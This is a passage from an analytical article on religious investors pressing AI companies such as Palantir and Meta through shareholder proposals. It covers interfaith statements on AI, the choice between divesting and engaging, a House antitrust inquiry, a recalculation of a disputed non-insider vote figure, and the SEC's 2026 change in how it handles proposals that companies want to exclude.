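Several other religious bodies started writing about AI after the Vatican did. In December 2025 the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America issued a report on AI, the first it had written for the whole denomination, according to Zellner and Devitt. When they wrote in mid-2026, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) was preparing policy for its General Assembly that year, and the Episcopal Church had authorised a task force to report in 2027. The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox and other churches, had called for binding regulation based on the precautionary principle, which means acting against a plausible harm before it is proven.

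Some religious leaders have endorsed the Catholic-sponsored Rome Call instead of writing their own text. According to Zellner and Devitt, the Jewish and Muslim leaders who signed it in January 2023 included Eliezer Simha Weisz, an Israeli chief rabbi, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah of the Fatwa Council in the United Arab Emirates. The Church of England's General Synod endorsed it in 2024.

ICCR's non-Catholic members mostly have to apply older and broader investment guidance to AI. ICCR's *Why Faith Groups Have Historically Practiced Sustainable and Responsible Investing* (2025) links to examples from eight traditions, including the Presbyterian Church, the United Church of Christ, the Quakers and the Islamic Finance Council. The list has no Baptist, Lutheran or Jewish entry, but ICCR says it is far from exhaustive. American Baptists, at least, are active members. ICCR also cites the 2016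 Edinburgh Finance Declaration as a statement of values that the world's leading faiths share.

Investors from these traditions do not all reason in the same way. Katie Carter, who directs faith-based investing at the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), says her church began this work in the 1970s because it saw a chance to use its money to advance its mission. The director of responsible investing at United Church Funds, which serves the United Church of Christ, told ICCR that his organization has both a moral and a fiduciary duty to its religious clients, meaning that it must also manage their money prudently. Muslim investors can choose among dozens of funds that follow Islamic law by excluding things like alcohol, pork, gambling and pornography, according to Catholic News Service's *Vatican bank head, experts promote faith-consistent investment funds* (2024). Those exclusions would not obviously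 apply to a company that sells cloud computing.

Zellner and Devitt find wide agreement that commercial logic alone should not govern how companies design and use AI, and that the human person must come first. A Catholic investor could say the same. The agreement also has practical results, as when the United Church of Canada's pension plan joined two Catholic institutions, Mercy Investment Services and CommonSpirit Health, in asking Alphabet to assess how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights.

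There is less agreement about war. In June 2026 the World Council of Churches joined more than 100 organizations in calling for a halt to the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps that lead from finding a target to striking it. The halt would cover systems that generate targets or support a commander's decisions, according to ICN's *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*. Leo XIV insists on responsible human control over lethal force, which could still allow software that advises a person. A Presbyterian and a Catholic investor might therefore agree that a company should disclose its military customers but disagree about which contracts it should refuse.

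### Whether to own AI companies at all

Investors who accept the same Catholic teaching can also reach opposite decisions about whether to hold shares in AI companies. In November 2024 Jean-Baptiste de Franssu, president of the Vatican bank, told Catholic News Service that it was not investing in some companies developing AI "because we do not understand how far this technology may have an impact" on human dignity. He was referring to weapons and other fields where a system might make life-and-death decisions. He spoke around the time of a London summit on *Mensuram Bonam*, which CBIS supported. CBIS, by contrast, has concluded that engagement is "critical to drive measurable progress" on AI, and that the size and influence of the leading companies make it more important for investors to use their voice.

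De Franssu's reason is precautionary. He thought the bank knew too little to be comfortable as an owner, though he did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. An investor who favours engagement could reply that owning shares is a good way to find out more, since shareholders can meet managers and have a right to file proposals. That reply works well when the investor wants to know how a company tests a chatbot on children, but less well for military contracts, where the company may be unable or unwilling to say what its customers do.

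An investor that refuses to hold shares also gives up its vote. Someone else owns the shares and may never ask about human dignity, and losing one small religious shareholder hardly affects a large technology company. But the investor stops profiting from conduct it objects to, which is reason enough for some believers. De Franssu recalled that when he arrived in 2014, a pope might say something on Sunday and the bank "would do exactly the contrary on Monday".

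A third group owns shares in these companies but does not necessarily engage with them. *Catholic funds hold millions in military AI firms* (Pan, 2026) found that at least six Catholic-branded funds held shares in Palantir, a software company that advertises an "AI-powered kill chain". ICCR members have filed a proposal at Palantir, but a Catholic saver cannot tell from the holdings alone whether a fund is pressing the company to change or just tracking the market. The saver would need to see the fund's votes and ask what it has said to the company. Zellner and Devitt recommend the same test for asset managers, and add that vague answers are also informative.

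They admit that AI is hard to avoid. Their own charity depends on it for research and used it to help draft the article. They compare this to the choice religious investors have faced over fossil fuels, where a church may object to the industry and still need to heat its buildings.

### The antitrust inquiry and ICCR's reply

Investors who keep their shares and press for change usually act together, which has brought them political trouble. On 30 July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee sent letters to 130 organizations in Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that presses companies on climate change. According to Global Sisters Report's *House committee accuses socially responsible investor groups of breaking antitrust law*, six of the recipients were Catholic, including CBIS, Mercy Investment Services and Investor Advocates for Social Justice, and eight others were faith-based.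 The committee told the recipients to preserve their documents and answer within two weeks.

The committee's theory was that financial institutions were colluding with activists to impose environmental and social goals on companies, possibly in breach of antitrust law. Its staff argued that this would raise costs for consumers. A finance executive who spoke anonymously to Global Sisters Report replied that investors may lawfully work together on long-term financial risks. Religion News Service's opinion piece *Jim Jordan’s attack on Catholic groups’ ethical investing* (2024) accused the committee's chairman of hypocrisy because he had complained a year earlier about attacks on Catholics' religious liberty.

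The letters concerned climate change, but members organise their AI work in much the same way, through working groups and joint filings, and the same legal theory could be used against the 60 co-filers at Microsoft. Even a weak case could deter a small congregation that cannot afford lawyers.

ICCR answered publicly on 26 August 2025, more than a year after the letters, with a statement on religious freedom. In ICCR's *Religious Organizations Underscore their Fundamental Right to Manage Their Investments* (2025), Sister Ann Scholz of the School Sisters of Notre Dame said that Catholic sisters do this work "because our faith demands it". The statement calls faith-consistent investing a fundamental right under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and the free exercise of religion. It also notes that Congress exempted church pension plans from the main federal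 law on private pensions.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to stop a church from choosing its investments by its beliefs, but a weaker one to an accusation of collusion. A religious motive would probably not excuse an otherwise illegal agreement, and the pension exemption concerns a different law. The investors answer the accusation more directly in one sentence of the statement, saying that they often cooperate on strategy but make "independent investment decisions". ICCR's secular members would need that defence most, since they could claim free speech but not the free exercise of religion.

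The investors also insist in the statement that they seek competitive returns and that companies that reduce social and environmental harm do better over the long term. Most of them no doubt believe this. But an investor who refuses for religious reasons to profit from autonomous weapons would have to refuse even if the returns were excellent, and only the argument from religious freedom would protect that choice.

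## What have these investors asked of AI companies, and what came of it?

In 2026, ICCR's members mostly asked AI companies for information, such as how customers use their products and what harm results. At Palantir and Meta, where founders control much of the vote, the requests failed. The investors report changes in conduct only from their work on child safety, and the evidence for those changes is their own account.

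### The sisters' request to Palantir

Palantir sells software that governments and companies use to combine and analyse their own data. Its customers include the US military and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants. Sister Susan Francois told Global Sisters Report (2026) that the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace acquired Palantir shares when they sold their fossil fuel holdings and moved into finance and technology. The congregation did not buy the shares in order to protest.

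The sisters first talked to Palantir privately, though little about those talks is public. In December 2025 they filed their proposal, which asked the board to publish the results of a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a company's products affect, or could affect, people's rights. The results would cover all of Palantir's products and services but leave out proprietary information.

PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies* reproduces the sisters' text. They wrote that ICE uses Palantir's AI to find people to detain by combining migrants' social media activity with other private data. They feared that health agencies' use of the software could expose undocumented patients. They also cited predictive policing, a police network in England that shares personal details of victims, children and witnesses, and reports that the US government had approached Palantir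 about merging its records on Americans. Most of these claims came from journalists and campaign groups, and Palantir disputes several of them.

By late February 2026 Palantir had not agreed to the request. It did put the proposal on the ballot for its annual meeting on 3 June, and the sisters welcomed that.

### The board's objections

The directors answered in Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. They wrote that Palantir sells software, not personal data, that it does not currently offer predictive policing tools, and that it is not building a master database of Americans. They said its work for ICE is meant to improve the quality of the agency's data and so reduce mistaken enforcement.

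The directors' main objection was confidentiality. Contracts bind Palantir to secrecy, and disclosing classified work can be a crime, so the directors said the company could not legally assess, for example, its work with ICE. They argued that an assessment with such gaps would be expensive, might damage relations with customers and would give shareholders no "materially useful information". They also pointed out that the UN Guiding Principles recognise legitimate commercial confidentiality.

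Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), the coalition that supported the sisters, published their replies. Aaron Acosta, its programme director, said that if press reports about Palantir were wrong, an independent assessment would dispel them. The sisters and IASJ accept that a company may adapt how it discloses sensitive information, but say it must still examine its effect on human rights and report how it does so.

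The sisters have the stronger argument on ordinary commercial secrets, since they had told Palantir to leave those out. Classified work is a harder case, because a report that omitted ICE and the military would leave out most of what worried them. But Palantir could still describe its own conduct, including what its contracts forbid and how often it has turned customers away. The directors had already disclosed a little of this when they wrote that Palantir had refused to work with some foreign government agencies, for example in China, because of human rights concerns.

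They also wrote that ethical and legal constraints limit the company's ability to monitor what customers do with its platforms. This is an odd argument against an assessment, because it suggests that Palantir itself may not know how customers use them.

### The interfaith letter

In April the sisters' supporters circulated a letter among religious leaders. More than 150 leaders and organisations signed it, according to the online petition *Urge Palantir to Assess and Disclose Human Rights Impacts*, including ICCR, Mercy Investment Services, the United Methodist Council of Bishops, the rabbinic group T'ruah and two chapters of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. One group of signatories said in School Sisters of Notre Dame's *Faith organizations call for evaluation of software’s human rights impact* that people of faith must protect human dignity, and that this responsibility "does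 not end where technology begins".

The signatories cited an 84 percent rise in the number of people in ICE detention between January 2025 and January 2026. That figure measures how much enforcement grew, but not how much of the growth depended on Palantir's software. Many signatories were congregations and campaign groups with no obvious stake in the company, so the letter could put moral pressure on the board but add few votes.

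Separately, 34 investors with more than $336 billion in assets wrote to Palantir's board on 14 May about its due diligence. In February, the New York City Comptroller had already asked the directors for an independent study of the company's work with ICE and the Department of Homeland Security (*Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, 2026). That request was similar, but it came from a secular official and did not rely on religious teaching.

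### Why the proposal and the press statements differ

The sisters' proposal cites the UN Guiding Principles, which Palantir says its own policy follows, and warns of "material legal, financial, and reputational risks". It does not mention the Pope, the Church or human dignity, but the sisters' press statements do draw on papal teaching. In February 2026 Francois echoed Leo XIV's call to use technology in defence of people. In October the congregation's supporters quoted the passage in *Magnifica Humanitas* on responsibility at every stage.

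Leo XIV released the encyclical five months after the sisters filed, which only partly explains why they did not cite Catholic teaching on AI. They could have cited *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican had published in January 2025.

The sisters have not publicly explained the difference, so the other reasons are inference. As with the Microsoft proposal, the filers needed votes from secular investors, in this case ones such as Norges Bank, which manages Norway's oil fund, and CalPERS, a Californian public pension fund. Palantir has also publicly accepted the UN Guiding Principles, so its directors have to answer an argument based on them. SEC rules limit a proposal to 500 words, which leaves little room for theology. A press statement has to interest Catholics, other religious investors and reporters, and the Pope's words probably matter more to them than a UN standard.

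Francois seems to see the moral and business arguments as compatible. She told Global Sisters Report (2026) that raising the question was "a moral and business imperative". The business argument is harder to demonstrate. According to Palantir, its shares returned about 135 percent in 2025, when many of these allegations were already public. The company may still face lawsuits or lose contracts, but investors who cared only about returns have had little reason to complain so far.

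After the vote, Francois said the result showed that "investors agree with Pope Leo and the Sisters". This overstates the result, because shareholders voted on a request for a human rights study, and some of them may not have read the encyclical.

### How many independent shareholders voted for it?

The annual meeting lasted less than 20 minutes, and Palantir announced that the proposal had failed. PRI records 12.47 percent in favour, while Investor Advocates for Social Justice gives 13 percent, citing Palantir's Form 8-K on the results. The two may have treated abstentions differently. The total was fairly good by the sisters' standards, since the best official result for any of their proposals that year was 14.8 percent, at General Motors.

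IASJ then announced that 56 percent of non-insider shareholders had voted in favour. It reached this figure by removing the votes of founders, directors and executives, on the assumption that they had all voted against. The arithmetic is simple:

non-insider support = total support ÷ non-insiders' share of the votes cast

Total support of 12.47 percent can equal 56 percent support among non-insiders only if non-insiders cast about 22 percent of the votes and insiders about 78 percent. If total support was 13 percent, insiders cast about 77 percent.

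Palantir's voting rules make this very unlikely. Its founders, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, hold special Class F shares. The company adjusts these shares' votes at each meeting so that the founders together have 49.999999 percent of the votes present. They could exceed that only if so few other people voted that the founders' ordinary shares already made up a majority. Insiders could have reached 77 or 78 percent only if holders of just 14 percent or so of the outside votes took part. Yet IASJ itself says that BlackRock, Vanguard and two other fund managers own over 22 percent of the company.

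The mistake probably comes from how IASJ counted Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. IASJ says it subtracted the insiders' shares listed in the proxy statement's ownership table. The table lists 157 million Class B shares for directors and executives, though only 100 million existed, because it includes 59.5 million shares that insiders had a right to acquire within 60 days through options and stock units. Nobody could vote those shares. Subtracting them removes almost 600 million votes that were never part of the total, which makes the group of independent voters look much smaller than it was.

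| | Insiders' share of votes | Non-insider support |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by IASJ's estimate | about 77–78% | 56% |
| Counting only shares that could vote | about 52% | about 26% |

The 52 percent is the founders' half plus a small share held by the other directors and executives. Dividing 12.47 by the remaining 48 percent gives about 26 percent. The exact figure depends on turnout, but it is far below a majority. Global Sisters Report wrote that "in one sense" the proposal had passed, but by these figures it did not.

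A quarter of the independent vote is still worth a board's attention, and IASJ could have made a good case with that lower figure. It is twice the official total, and the supporters included Norges Bank, CalPERS, New York City's five pension plans and the British asset manager L&G.

### The Presbyterians sell and the sisters refile

At the same meeting, shareholders rejected a second human rights proposal, led by the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) with co-filers including the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate. It asked for an independent report on how Palantir checks whether customers use its defence products to violate human rights or the laws of war. PRI's *Customer Use of Products Contributing to Human Rights Harms at Palantir Technologies* shows that the filers cited Palantir's work for Israel and ICE, as well as Project Maven, a US military system that uses machine learning to identify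 enemy assets. Palantir's directors denied that the company had any connection with the automated targeting systems that Israel has allegedly used in Gaza.

Less than four weeks later, the church's General Assembly voted unanimously to divest from Palantir and GE Aerospace, according to The New Arab's *US Presbyterian Church votes to recognise Gaza genocide* (2026). Baptist News Global quotes the reason as "their contribution to human rights violations" in the United States, Palestine and several other places. The decision followed an established procedure. The church's investment committee recommends selling when engagement does not change a company's behaviour, according to Palestine Justice Network's *Presbyterian Church (USA) Overtures for the 227th General Assembly* (2026).

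Instead, the sisters refiled their proposal in October 2026. Their supporters added newer allegations, including that Palantir's technology had played a part in military attacks that killed 123 children in Iran. Palantir still refuses to carry out the assessment, again because of its confidentiality agreements. Other investors have until 25 December to join as co-filers.

Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, shareholders can refile a proposal only if it wins at least 5 percent of the vote the first time and 15 percent the second. Because the founders cast about half the votes, the sisters would need around 30 percent of the rest to refile after a second vote, somewhat more than they probably won in June.

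So far neither the Presbyterians nor the sisters have obtained a report, still less a change in what Palantir sells or to whom.

### Meta and the limits of blaming founders

The Presbyterian Church and the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow asked Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to explain how it would meet its climate commitments while building data centres for AI. The Adrian Dominican Sisters' investment board co-filed the request. According to Presbyterian Outlook's *MRTI publishes 2026 Shareholder Resolution Directory with proxy vote recommendations* (2026), the church's Katie Carter said that Meta's direct emissions from data centre energy had risen 223 percent since 2019.

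Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, owns about 14 percent of the company but holds nearly 60 percent of the voting rights because his shares carry ten votes each. No proposal can pass without his support. In *Insider Shares at Tech Companies Present Governance Risk to Investors*, Minette (2026) of Mercy Investment Services describes this as a danger to good management because the board may never have to confront what other shareholders think. She also gives estimates by the firm Proxy Impact of how the votes would have gone without Zuckerberg's shares. The table compares some of these estimates with the official results, which also appear in corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*.

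| Proposal at Meta in 2026 | All votes | Without Zuckerberg's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report voting results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.1% |
| Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on climate commitments and AI's energy use | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Report on AI and data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 13.2% |
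| Link executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

These estimates imply that Zuckerberg cast about 69 percent of the votes. This is plausible, because his share of the votes cast rises when other shareholders don't vote, and Meta's share structure has no adjustment like Palantir's.

Zuckerberg blocked equal voting rights, which independent shareholders overwhelmingly supported. But a majority of those shareholders opposed each request about AI, climate or human rights, so those requests would have failed even without his votes. On the corrected figures, the sisters' proposal at Palantir would also have failed without the founders' votes. Founder control makes support for religious investors' proposals look smaller than it is, but these investors have not yet persuaded most other shareholders. The large index funds are probably a good part of the reason. IASJ cites research by Majority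 Action that found BlackRock and Vanguard voted against all or nearly all shareholder proposals in 2025.

### The SEC stops refereeing

The sisters' and the Presbyterians' proposals at least went to a vote. Until recently, a company that wanted to leave a proposal off its ballot would normally ask the SEC's staff to confirm that the rules allowed it. In November 2025 the agency announced that it would stop giving its view on most of these requests for the 2026 season. Presbyterian Outlook reports that the official reason was limited capacity after a government shutdown.

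The Presbyterian committee told its investors to expect companies to omit any proposal they challenged. Companies used the new freedom to exclude 97 proposals by ICCR members, including one that the American Baptist Home Mission Societies had filed at Amazon. Palantir and Meta could also have tried to exclude proposals but chose to hold votes, perhaps because they knew they would win.

Carter called the season's developments "unprecedented threats to the shareholder process". Her side's best argument is that a company now judges its own case. An investor who disagrees can sue, but a small congregation can rarely afford to, and the company knows this when it decides.

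The SEC's position has some merit, because each proposal takes up time at both the company and the agency, and the Presbyterian committee reviewed 412 of them in 2026, up from 219 the year before. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, went further in an October 2025 speech, questioning whether Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, gives shareholders any right to put purely advisory requests to a vote. If companies and courts accepted that view, it would threaten nearly everything ICCR's members file.

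The old system did not always protect religious investors either. The SEC's staff allowed Ford to leave out the sisters' proposal on unions, and they would no doubt have approved some of the 97 exclusions too. But under the old system, filers got an outside opinion on a company's reasons, and companies had to consider that the staff might reject them.

### Child safety

Investors claim the most practical progress on child safety. CBIS says it helped bring about detection tools, messaging features and contact limits, product changes that go well beyond a promise to publish a report.

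No one would have expected this from the votes. The child safety proposal at Meta won 11 percent of independent votes, the lowest figure in the table above. Katie McCloskey of Mercy Investment Services told Global Sisters Report that boards often act on an issue even though a proposal about it never won a majority. That may have happened here. To separate the investors' influence from that of parents and lawmakers, one would need to know what each company was planning before CBIS first raised the subject, and the companies have little reason to publish that.
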